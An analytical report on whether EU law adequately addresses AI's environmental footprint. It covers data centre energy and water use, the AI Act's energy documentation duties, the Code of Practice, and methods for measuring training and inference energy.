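# Is the European Union's approach to the environmental footprint of AI adequate?

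## AI's use of energy and resources, and what the EU has promised

Artificial intelligence has an environmental footprint because it runs on physical machines. Manufacturers make these machines from mined and refined materials, and operators run them in data centres (buildings full of servers, with their own power supply and cooling), which use electricity and, in many places, water. The European Union has no single law on this footprint. It relies on several laws written for other purposes: safe AI products, energy efficiency, carbon pricing, product design, company reporting and, most recently, the faster building of data centres. Whether these laws are adequate depends on what the footprint consists of and what the EU has promised to achieve.

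### Where the footprint arises

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, using large clusters of specialised chips that may run for weeks or months. Inference is the computation each time somebody uses the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training uses energy once per model, however many people use it later. A single use takes very little energy by comparison, but inference continues for as long as the model has users, so for a popular model its total energy use can overtake that of training. In *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2025), a legal critique for an event ahead of the COP30 climate summit, Le Goff argued that inference often makes up a significant portion of a system's energy use, and he counted its neglect among the main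 gaps in EU law.

The energy used per AI request varies widely by task. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose estimates nearly everyone in this debate uses, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (4 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, under 1% of what the world's data centres consume. But video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

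So falling energy use per task has not reduced the total. The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year before. Economists call it a rebound effect when efficiency makes a service cheaper and the extra use cancels part or all of the energy saved. Some of AI's growth is surely rebound, but some is demand for things no earlier model could do at any price, and it is impossible to separate the two from usage figures alone.

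Cooling adds to AI's footprint because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat. The electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment is called the IT load, and cooling and other overhead come on top of it. AI has made the heat harder to remove because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households. Many operators remove the heat by evaporating water, and data centres also use water indirectly when the power stations that supply them need it for cooling. Systems that recirculate their coolant need less water but often more electricity. The industry's standard ratios for energy and water are power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE), but neither measures how much computing a data centre does or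 what the computing is for.

The embodied footprint is the emissions, materials and water that go into making and disposing of hardware, as opposed to running it. *In focus* (2025), an article by the European Commission's energy department, lists the use of critical raw materials and electronic waste among the environmental impacts of data centres but quantifies neither. Much of this footprint falls outside the EU, since most advanced chips are made in East Asia. Each generation of chips does so much more work per unit of electricity than the last that operators have a reason to replace equipment long before it wears out, which saves energy in use but adds to the embodied footprint.

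### What the totals show, and why they differ

Nearly all published figures cover data centres as a whole, and AI is only part of what data centres do. The same building may hold a bank's records, a streaming service and a chatbot, and operators do not publish how much of the IT load each one uses. The IEA's category of AI-focused data centres helps somewhat, but AI also runs in ordinary cloud facilities. A question typed in Lisbon may go to a server in Virginia, and the developer may have trained the model anywhere. The EU's total therefore leaves out part of the footprint of Europeans' use of AI, and it includes work that European sites do for customers elsewhere. No electricity total includes chip manufacturing.

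Only a few figures are in circulation. The Commission's 2025 article and ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a news item from an EU service for energy agencies, both give a world estimate from the IEA, which has since updated it. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) gives IEA figures for the EU that are slightly lower than those the Commission published. The capacity figures come from the European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026), a June policy paper that took them from a study by Technopolis and other consultancies. The higher of the two common estimates of the EU share comes from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and justice databases.

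| What the figure covers | Latest year | 2030 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh | European Commission, 2025; ManagEnergy |
| World electricity use, updated | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | IEA |
| EU electricity use | 70 TWh (2024) | 115 TWh | European Commission, 2025 |
| EU electricity use | 68 TWh (2024) | 114 TWh | The Brussels Times |
| EU installed capacity | 12 GW (2025) | 28 GW | European Commission, 2026 |
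| Share of EU electricity | about 2.5% | no figure | European Commission, 2026 |
| Share of EU electricity | about 3% | no figure | eu-LISA |

The two global estimates are consistent, because they are a year apart and the 17% growth that the IEA reports for 2025 accounts for the difference. The projection for 2030 has hardly changed.

The gap between 2.5% and 3% may not reflect a real difference in how much electricity data centres use. Seventy terawatt-hours is 2.5% of 2,800 and 3% of about 2,330, so both shares could rest on the same consumption, with the lower one measured against all the electricity generated in the EU and the higher one against only what reaches final customers. Rounding, the choice of year and the definition of a data centre (for example, whether it includes a server room in an office basement) can each change the result by as much.

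Capacity, in gigawatts, is the most power that data centres could draw at one moment, while electricity use, in terawatt-hours, is what they draw over a year. Running at full capacity all year, 12 GW of data centres would use about 105 TWh. The IEA's figure of 70 TWh is roughly two thirds of that, which is plausible. The 2030 figures are harder to reconcile, because 28 GW could use 245 TWh and the IEA expects 115 TWh, less than half. Perhaps many of Europe's data centres will be partly empty in 2030, since operators fill new buildings gradually and, as the IEA notes, often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Or perhaps the consultants expect much more growth than the IEA does. Either way, 28 GW and 115 TWh should not be presented as a single forecast.

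All the EU totals are estimates, because nobody has measured the whole sector. The European Commission admitted in 2025 that there were no precise consumption data. Reporting is now mandatory, but only about 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

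There is a reasonable case that 2.5% or 3% is not a lot. The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as in running factories and power grids, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, nearly four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But these potential savings depend on energy companies and others overcoming barriers such as a lack of digital skills, and savings in one country's factories do not relieve another country's overloaded grid.

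Data centres raise concern because their electricity demand is growing and falls heavily on a few places. In the Roadmap, the European Commission cites an IEA estimate that data centres will drive more than 20% of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030. European demand is concentrated around Dublin, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Paris. The Irish Times, citing Reuters, reported that data centres accounted for 22% of all energy consumed in Ireland in 2024, more than all urban households, but the official Irish statistic behind that number covers metered electricity, not all energy. Data centres can put serious strain on a few places even though their average share across the EU is 2.5%.

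### What the EU has promised

The EU's broadest commitments are in the European Climate Law, a binding regulation of 2021. The EU must cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* links the Commission's plans for data centres to this target. The EU must also reach climate neutrality by 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions. In early 2026 it amended the law to require a net cut of 90% by 2040, and international carbon credits may supply up to five percentage points of that cut from 2036. Under energy efficiency law, the EU has a separate target of making final energy consumption in 2030 at least 11.7% lower than it had projected in 2020.

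These targets apply to the whole economy rather than to data centres specifically, so one sector may grow if others shrink faster. The EU could meet every target while AI's consumption doubled, or miss them all because of cars and boilers, so they are a poor measure of AI alone. They matter for AI mainly because data centres compete for clean power. Electricity from a wind farm that supplies a new data centre cannot replace gas elsewhere. Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, raised this objection in her submission to the Commission, *Public consultation on the legislative proposal for a Cloud and AI Development* (2025).

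One of the EU's promises is specifically about data centres. In its 2020 strategy, *Shaping Europe's Digital Future*, the Commission announced initiatives to make them "climate-neutral, highly energy-efficient and sustainable" by 2030 at the latest, but the strategy imposed no duty on anyone.

It is hard to say whether the promise of climate-neutral data centres by 2030 still stands. Irion points out that the Commission did not renew it in its priorities for 2024 to 2029. But de Briant reported in *EU data centers could see key energy performance standards and rating labels* (2026) that the Commission, in a draft report from February 2026, still gave that aim as its reason for planning minimum standards. Four months later, in the data centre chapter of the Roadmap, the Commission wrote of "sustainable integration" into the energy system and repeated its plan to triple capacity within five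 to seven years, but did not mention the 2030 aim. The industry's association has restated its commitment to climate-neutral data centres, as Carrilho reported in *European Data Centre Association Reaffirms Sustainability Goals as AI Drives Power Demand* (2026). The Commission's aim is probably best described as neither withdrawn nor binding, with four years left to meet it.

It is also unclear what "climate-neutral" would mean for a data centre. On a loose reading, an operator qualifies by buying renewable energy certificates equal to its yearly consumption, even if gas plants supply it on windless nights. Irion wants a much stricter reading, under which the power must be fossil-free, locally generated, additional to what the grid already had, and publicly verifiable. She also accuses policymakers of wilfully conflating sustainability with efficiency. It is hard to prove that they did so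 wilfully, and the rating scheme that the Commission has since drawn up covers water, clean energy and waste heat as well as efficiency. But she is right to distinguish the two, because an operator can halve a site's energy overhead, double the computing in it, and still use far more electricity than before.

### The laws and their status

As of December 2026, the relevant laws are at different stages. The AI Act is in force, and since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose AI models (companies that put models capable of many different tasks on the EU market under their own name) to document the models' energy use. The Energy Efficiency Directive, rewritten in 2023, is also in force and requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report on their performance. Under that directive, the Commission adopted an A-to-G rating label on 21 September 2026 through a delegated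 act, a detailed rule that Parliament or the Council of member governments can block within a scrutiny period. The act does not apply yet, and the first labels should follow in 2027. Binding minimum performance standards for data centres are under consultation until 14 December 2026, and ManagEnergy gives the second quarter of 2027 as the date for a proposal. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which would speed up the building of data centres, is still a proposal. The Emissions Trading System, which caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry and uses tradable allowances, is in force and affects data centres mostly through the price of electricity. Ecodesign rules for servers and the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive are in force too, although an amendment in early 2026 released most companies from the reporting directive. The Commission is also preparing a voluntary agreement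 with the industry, and Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) drew on a leaked draft of it in late November.

### Five tests of adequacy

Judging whether the EU's approach is adequate requires a standard, and the promises above are too broad or too vague to serve as one on their own. Five tests make the question easier to answer.

1. Coverage of the footprint. The rules should reach inference as well as training, water as well as electricity, and the making of hardware as well as its use. A law that counts a building's electricity and ignores its chips covers only part.
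2. Comparable measurement. Two companies that do the same work on the same equipment should arrive at the same figure. If one counts cooling and idle servers and the other leaves them out, their numbers are useless side by side.
3. Disclosure to people who can use it. A grid planner needs the expected load of a particular site, a customer choosing between models needs energy per task, and a town needs to know about its water. A figure in a confidential file helps none of them.
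4. Limits on actual consumption. This means a binding ceiling on electricity, water or emissions in absolute terms. A ratio such as PUE does not count, since it can improve while consumption climbs.
5. Enforcement. Some authority must be able to check what companies report, and must be willing to penalise those that report falsely or not at all.

How people weigh these tests will depend on what they think the policy is for. Those who think its aim is transparency will care most about measurement and disclosure, and need not see the lack of a ceiling as a fault. The IEA comes close to this position when it asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure so that forecasts improve and power systems can prepare. Those who want lower consumption will care most about the fourth test, and would consider a doubling of electricity use a failure even if the public could track it.

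Much of the disagreement is about whether published figures change what companies build and what customers buy. Le Goff thinks they could, by shifting demand towards firms with a better environmental record, and he recommends transparency because he believes people can reduce what they can measure. He also doubts that incomplete figures and voluntary codes will have that effect. If he is right on both points, the two camps want much the same thing in the short run, complete and verified figures, and disagree only about whether to impose a ceiling as well.

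## What the AI Act requires developers to record about energy

The AI Act is the only EU law that requires a company to quantify the energy use of an individual AI model. The EU's other laws count energy by building, company or power station. The Act's few provisions on energy are scattered among more than a hundred articles. Nearly all of them are about records, and none limits consumption.

### General-purpose models

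The main duty is in Article 53, which requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 53*). Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the computing resources used to train the model (for example, the number of arithmetic operations), the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*). A provider that does not know the energy consumption may base its figure on the computing resources.

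Under this fallback, a developer multiplies the number of chips it used by the hours they ran and by the chip's rated power. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, note that this gives an upper limit, because chips rarely work at their theoretical peak. They worry more that large developers will use the estimate to keep their real consumption private. These companies probably meter their electricity already, since it is one of their main costs, but they can record the estimate instead because Annex XI does not rank a measurement above it.

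Nobody outside the company sees the documentation unless an authority asks for it. Developers don't have to enter it in a register or file it yearly, and an authority that obtains a figure must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate package of information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what this package must contain, including the model's architecture, licence and input formats, but does not list energy. The public receives a summary of the training data but no information about electricity.

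The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Providers of those older models have until 2 August 2027. Developers replace models quickly, so some of the older ones will probably leave the market before their providers have to document them.

The provider of an open-source model is exempt from the documentation duty if it releases the model under a free licence and publishes the weights (the model's internal numbers), the architecture and information on usage. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. Ebert and colleagues want to abolish the exemption because open-source developers do not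 have to publish anything about energy. They have a good point about training, since only the developer can know how much energy that used. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and measure how much energy it uses to run, which no outsider can do with a closed one.

### High-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 11* sets a parallel duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. Providers must have their documentation ready before the system goes on the market. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that test certain products.

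The relevant entry in the European Commission's *Annex IV* covers the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system, but does not mention energy. An authority that wants a figure in kilowatt-hours has to calculate it, which requires knowing which chips were used. Annex IV requires a description of the hardware on which the finished system will run, but not of the hardware used to train it.

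*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the start date. Documentation for the sensitive purposes is now due from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027, so nobody yet has to record the computing used to develop a high-risk system. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, and a single unit sold before that date exempts every later unit of the same model. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, and the omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses.

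The omnibus did not change the 2024 wording of the energy provisions in Article 53, Article 112 and Annexes IV, XI and XII, or the date from which the duty on general-purpose models applies.

### Standards, voluntary codes and reviews

Article 40 requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards organisations for standards. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the request must cover ways of reducing what high-risk systems consume over their lifecycle, and the "energy-efficient development of general-purpose AI models". A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but following one is voluntary. No such standard is available yet, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The SDIA, an alliance that promotes sustainable digital infrastructure, complains that the Commission rushed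 out a standardisation request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final.

Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct, which any company that makes or uses AI may adopt. The AI Office and national governments must support these codes, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists energy-efficient programming and training among their possible subjects. The article has applied since August 2026. It does not require any company to record anything, and if a company adopts a code, the code determines who sees its records. Le Goff calls this reliance on voluntary codes a loophole because companies can keep prioritizing performance over sustainability.

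The nearest the Act comes to a limit on energy use is a review requirement in Article 112 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*). By 2 August 2028, the Commission must publish a report on the progress of the energy standards and on whether further measures, including binding ones, are necessary. It must also evaluate the voluntary codes by that date.

### What Parliament wanted in 2023

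The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained only the entry on computing resources in Annex IV and the voluntary codes. The European Parliament went much further in its negotiating position of 14 June 2023, but gave up most of its additions in talks with the member governments, which ended that December. Parliament used the term "foundation model" for roughly what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

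| Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Providers of foundation models must use standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste | The Commission must request standards; following them is voluntary |
| Foundation models must be able to measure and log energy and resource use over their lifecycle | Providers document known or estimated energy consumption |
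| High-risk systems must log energy use and environmental impact in all phases of their lifecycle | Providers document the computing resources used in development |
| Risk management for high-risk systems covers the environment | Risk management covers health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Organisations using high-risk systems assess foreseeable harm to the environment | Some of these organisations assess the effect on fundamental rights |

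Parliament's text also had a weakness, because its duty to use standards to save energy would not have applied until the standards existed. Even if Parliament had won on every point, that duty would have no effect today. The loss of the logging requirements probably mattered more, since they covered use as well as development and would have prevented the long argument over whether the Act covers inference.

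### The Code of Practice

Annex XI leaves much unspecified, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in some of the gaps. In the Transparency Chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July of that year, signatories commit to keeping the documentation that Article 53 requires. The chapter includes a standard form for this documentation, with an entry for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. Developers may measure or estimate this figure, and they must describe their method.

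A developer that cannot estimate the figure because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information may instead state what kind of information it lacks. Annex XI has no such exception. Developers should seldom need this exception, since they know how many chip-hours they paid for and manufacturers publish the power ratings of their chips. Still, the Act places no direct duties on cloud companies or data centre operators, and a small developer has little leverage over either. Germany has dealt with this problem in its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which, as Ebert and colleagues point out, requires data centre operators to tell each customer every year how much energy is attributable to that customer.

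The form also has an entry for inference, but it covers computation rather than energy. The developer chooses a task, such as generating a certain amount of text, and records how many operations the model needs for it. The drafters explained in a footnote that inference is part of the "energy consumption of the model" but also depends on things other than the model, such as the equipment it runs on, so they limited the entry to what the model itself determines.

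Most large developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the inference entry as a crucial addition with a big caveat, because a signatory may leave the Code at any time and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The omnibus weakened the Code's position a little further by removing the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU. That power might have extended the inference entry to companies that never signed.

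### The case that the Act leaves out too much

The fullest criticism of these provisions comes from two papers from autumn 2024 by Alder, Ebert, Herbrich and Hacker, who work in law and computer science. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* lists seven gaps and ambiguities. The longer paper lists six, which largely overlap with those seven.

Ebert and colleagues consider the omission of inference the most serious gap in these requirements. They cite measurements of the BLOOM family of language models, in which inference had consumed as much energy as training after 200 to 500 million uses, depending on the size of the model. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to an estimate repeated in their 2026 paper, and a service of that size would pass even the higher number in about five hours. This comparison overstates the case, because the largest models now take far more energy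 to train than BLOOM did and so reach that point later.

According to the 2026 paper, the final training run also accounted for only 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, and research and development for 64.5%, which leaves about 30% for everything else, including inference. These figures are shares of a budget, not of electricity, and cover one company in one year. If they are typical at all, adding inference to Annex XI would still leave out most of the energy a developer uses, because the ordinary meaning of "used to train the model" does not include experiments and abandoned runs.

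The Act also does not cover indirect emissions, those that result from what customers do with AI. The papers' main example is oil and gas exploration, and the longer one cites press reports that Microsoft marketed its AI to ExxonMobil for this use. The papers propose that companies that deploy AI report such emissions, with estimates where measurement is impossible. This is probably their hardest proposal to carry out, because someone would have to decide how much of an oil field's output is due to the software that helped to find it, and the oil company may have to account for the same emissions under other laws.

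The AI Act also omits water use. Data centres in the EU must report their water use under the Energy Efficiency Directive, but nobody has to report how much of it is for AI, and the directive does not cover a data centre in Arizona that serves users in Europe. Alder and colleagues also identify toxic materials as an omission.

One of their objections is now much weaker. They feared that a company making a minor adjustment to somebody else's model (fine-tuning) would count as the provider of a new model, with all the duties that brings. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, the company generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. This threshold protects small firms, as the authors wanted, but it also leaves some energy consumption unrecorded. In an example from the longer paper, fine-tuning a BLOOM model took 7,571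 kilowatt-hours, about 15% of the energy of the original training and probably well below the threshold.

In their 2026 paper, Ebert and colleagues argue that all climate-related figures should be published so that customers, researchers and campaigners can put pressure on developers. The usual objection is that the figures would reveal trade secrets. They reply that a model's energy use depends on so many things (its architecture, the way it groups requests, the cooling of the building) that no rival could infer trade secrets from it. This is convincing for energy per request. But they also want companies to publish how many requests they handle, from which a rival would learn a good deal about how the business is doing. They concede that providers may find this commercially sensitive. A single annual total per product would reveal less, but outsiders would find it very hard to check.

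Publication would probably need new legislation. The Commission has been exploring an energy label for general-purpose models, but the AI Act gives it no legal basis for one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

### Does the Act already cover inference?

Alder and colleagues accept that the energy entry in Annex XI is about development, but propose using a different requirement to estimate the energy used to run the model. Annexes XI and XII both require a description of the "technical means" needed to build the model into a product, and both give infrastructure as an example. Alder and colleagues argue that infrastructure includes the hardware needed to run the model, and that a company that knows the hardware can estimate the energy used by each request.

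The wording supports them on hardware. It would be hard to describe the infrastructure for a large model without mentioning chips, and a company that builds a high-risk system on the model needs to know about them anyway, because Annex IV requires it to describe the hardware its system will run on. The inference from hardware to energy is weaker. The legislators included "energy consumption" in Annex XI but not in Annex XII, which suggests that they did not mean product makers to receive it. This reading also yields almost no information about the most heavily used models, because customers reach them over the internet. The only infrastructure those customers need is a connection and an access key, while the chips stay in the provider's data centre.

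The drafters of the Code relied more directly on the energy entry itself. It refers to the energy consumption "of the model", while the entry just above it refers to resources used "to train the model", and lawyers tend to assume that different words have different meanings. Ebert and colleagues objected in 2026 that the provision concerns only the "process for the development". This objection does not seem decisive, because the opening words of the list also cover the elements of the model, and the first item, the technical means of integration, matters only after development is over.

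There is a stronger reason to think the energy requirement covers only training. A provider that does not know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the "computational resources used", and the only computing resources the list mentions are those for training. The timing also supports this reading, because a provider needs its documentation when the model reaches the market, before customers have used it, although it must keep the documentation up to date afterwards.

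The text can probably be read to include the energy of a typical request, which a developer can measure before release, but it can hardly be read to include a running total for all users. To get that total, the longer 2024 paper proposes that companies that deploy AI report how many requests they make, perhaps monthly.

The Commission could end the argument by amending Annexes XI and XII to cover inference. Article 53 allows it to do so by delegated act "in light of evolving technological developments", and both 2024 papers urge it to. The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seems to qualify as such a development. In tests that Ebert and colleagues report in their 2026 paper, these models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning. So far the Commission has ordered a study of methods for measuring energy use in both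 training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

### Environmental harm as a risk to manage

Recording energy use does not by itself reduce it, but two articles of the AI Act may go further. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Ebert and colleagues (2024) argue that both duties already include environmental harm. They start from Article 1, which names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection as examples of the fundamental rights that the Act protects. Strictly speaking, none of the three is a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ebert and colleagues doubt that the legislators made such a basic mistake three times in one sentence, and infer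 that the Act uses "fundamental rights" in a wider sense throughout.

To put this into practice, they propose a sustainability impact assessment, in which a developer would compare designs by environmental impact as well as performance. The developer would consider, for instance, whether a simple statistical model could do the job of a large neural network, or whether an existing model could be adapted instead of training a new one. If two options performed about equally well, the developer would have to choose the greener one. They would apply this requirement to every AI system, because a system's carbon footprint is often unrelated to whether the law classes it as high-risk.

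One reply is that the AI Act is a product safety law, as Le Goff also describes it. Such laws protect people from what a product may do to them, and the electricity used to make it is a matter for energy law. The Act's text mostly supports this reply, because the legislators named the environment where they wanted to include it. The definition of a "serious incident", for example, lists serious harm to property or the environment separately from breaches of fundamental rights. Parliament's version of Article 9 also named the environment, but the final version does not.

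Even if a court accepted the paper's reading, it would achieve less than hoped. Article 9 covers risks from a system's use, not its development, as the paper acknowledges, so training would stay outside it. By definition, systemic risk must come from a model's advanced capabilities, and high electricity consumption is not obviously one of those. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), none of them environmental. The assessment makes more sense as a proposal for a future law than as an account of this one. The paper also asks for Articles 9 and 55 to be clarified, which suggests some awareness of this.

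### How other countries compare

The Act has gaps, but of the eleven jurisdictions that Ebert and colleagues compared in 2026, only the EU has binding rules on disclosing the energy use of AI models. The United States has no such federal rules, and its federal government has been cutting back environmental oversight to speed up AI. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not to disclose their computing or energy use. Ebert and colleagues consider the British and Canadian approaches close to the American one.

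China and Japan concentrate on data centres. China has mandatory efficiency standards for them but no public reporting. Japan makes large energy users, including data centres, report their consumption and their plans to improve. It has also set a target for data centres to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 by 2030, with possible fines, though one analysis considers this only moderately ambitious. Neither country has requirements for individual models, but both press operators to use energy more efficiently, which the AI Act does not attempt.

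Ebert and colleagues fear that differences in disclosure rules will encourage companies to do their computing where the rules are weakest while serving customers everywhere. That is a real danger with rules on data centres, which apply only inside the EU. The danger is smaller with the AI Act, because the duty to document energy depends on where a company sells its model. A developer that trains a model in Texas and offers it in France has to record the energy just as if it had trained the model in Lyon.

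## How a model's energy use can be measured

The AI Act requires developers to document how much energy a general-purpose model consumes, but it does not define what the measurement should include. A developer could read the sensors on its chips, put meters on its servers, or assign the model a share of the data centre's electricity use. All three figures would be true, but the highest could easily be twice the lowest.

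### Chips, servers and buildings

Energy use is easiest to measure at the chip. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the world's AI computing, have built-in sensors that developers can read with ordinary monitoring software. But these sensors don't measure the energy used by the server's general-purpose processors, memory, network cards and fans. Alder and colleagues conclude that chip-level figures significantly underestimate the total and advise against using them for comprehensive tracking.

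A developer can instead measure the energy use of whole servers, with meters in the power distribution units that supply them. This captures everything inside the server, and the result still depends closely on factors the developer controls, such as the size of the model, the amount of data and the efficiency of the software. But not all data centres meter electricity at this level, and installing the equipment takes time, which is probably harder on small companies than on Amazon or Microsoft.

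Measuring the whole facility's energy use includes cooling and power supply losses. This gives the most complete total and rewards developers who choose an efficient site, but it combines the effects of the model and the building. The average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of large data centres worldwide was 1.58 in 2023. A training run in a building with that PUE would appear to use 44% more energy than an identical run in a building with a PUE of 1.1.

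Alder and colleagues recommend adding up the consumption of all the servers a developer used and reporting each data centre's PUE alongside it. Readers can multiply the two numbers to get the full total, or ignore the PUE when comparing models. This seems the best option, since it separates the developer's performance from the building operator's. However, PUE is an average for a whole site, and the hall with the AI servers may need more or less cooling than the rest.

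One proposal would let developers without meters estimate server power from the manufacturer's peak values, but would require developers that have measurements to use them. Because such estimates are usually too high, a company embarrassed by its estimate has a reason to install meters.

Inference is harder to measure than training. A training cluster may work on a single job for weeks, while an inference server handles many people's requests at once and then sits idle until more arrive. The French telecoms company Orange cites this sharing of equipment as a reason why it is difficult to isolate the impact of one AI system. Energy per request is an average, so whoever calculates it has to decide which energy and which requests to count. If a company leaves out the idle servers it keeps switched on for busy hours, a service that is idle half the day looks as efficient as one that is always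 full.

### From power to emissions

The calculation itself is simple:

- Server energy = average server power × hours of use
- Facility energy = server energy × PUE
- Emissions = facility energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour generated.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on 1,000 servers that draw 8 kilowatts each for 60 days. Over those 1,440 hours, the servers use 1,000 × 8 × 1,440 ≈ 11.5 million kilowatt-hours, or 11.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The finished model then answers one billion queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, or 0.3 GWh a day. After about 38 days, inference has used more energy than training did.

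The 38-day figure holds only if both phases are measured in the same way. The table shows how it changes when the measurement boundary moves, assuming a PUE of 1.58 and chips that account for 60% of a server's power.

| What the developer counts | Training | Inference per day | Inference passes training after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, for both | 11.5 GWh | 0.30 GWh | 38 days |
| Whole facility, for both | 18.2 GWh | 0.47 GWh | 38 days |
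| Whole facility for training, servers for inference | 18.2 GWh | 0.30 GWh | 61 days |
| Chips for training, servers for inference | 6.9 GWh | 0.30 GWh | 23 days |
| Servers for both, plus experiments before the final run | 126.7 GWh | 0.30 GWh | 422 days |

A wider boundary changes the totals but not the comparison, provided the developer applies it to both phases. Mixing boundaries can nearly triple the answer, from 23 to 61 days, and this can easily happen by accident when one number comes from a technical paper and the other from a press release. The last row assumes that experiments and abandoned runs use ten times as much energy as the final run, roughly the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 computing budget. Whether to count them matters far more here than whether to measure the servers or the whole building, and it can't be decided by metering because it depends on what is considered part of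 the model.

Emissions vary even more. With electricity at 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, typical of a grid that runs mostly on nuclear or hydropower, the 18.2 GWh would cause about 910 tonnes of emissions. At 600 grams, on a grid with a lot of coal, the same model would cause about 10,900 tonnes. A label or standard that covers only emissions would therefore be a poor measure of how well a developer had designed its model.

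### What companies have disclosed

Google has published the most detailed account of inference by a large provider, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). Its researchers metered the servers that run the Gemini assistant while the public was using it, and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. They counted the energy used by the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines and the building's overhead, and argued that narrower methods miss a material part of the total. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that idle machines accounted for 10% of the figure, and that the median prompt caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

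The boundary is wide, but the figure excludes training and, as Axios pointed out in *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), image and video generation. It is also a median, so half of all prompts use less and half use more. Calculating total energy use from the number of prompts requires the mean instead, which a small share of very long requests could push well above 0.24.

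Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* sets out the further choices behind the emissions and water figures. Google included a share of the emissions from making the hardware. It used market-based accounting for electricity, which counts the emissions of the power a company has contracted to buy instead of those of the local grid. It counted only the water consumed at its own sites, which leaves out water consumed at power stations. These choices are common practice, but a company with the same servers and fewer clean energy contracts would report higher emissions. Jhaveri and Palat's *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (2025) accuses companies of buying renewable credits to obscure their true emissions.

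Google also reported that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months and emissions 44-fold. The difference implies that emissions per unit of energy fell by about a quarter, and that the rest of the emissions reduction came from using less energy. Figures that change this quickly need a date. By Google's figures, a label printed at the start of that year would have overstated energy per median prompt 33-fold by the end.

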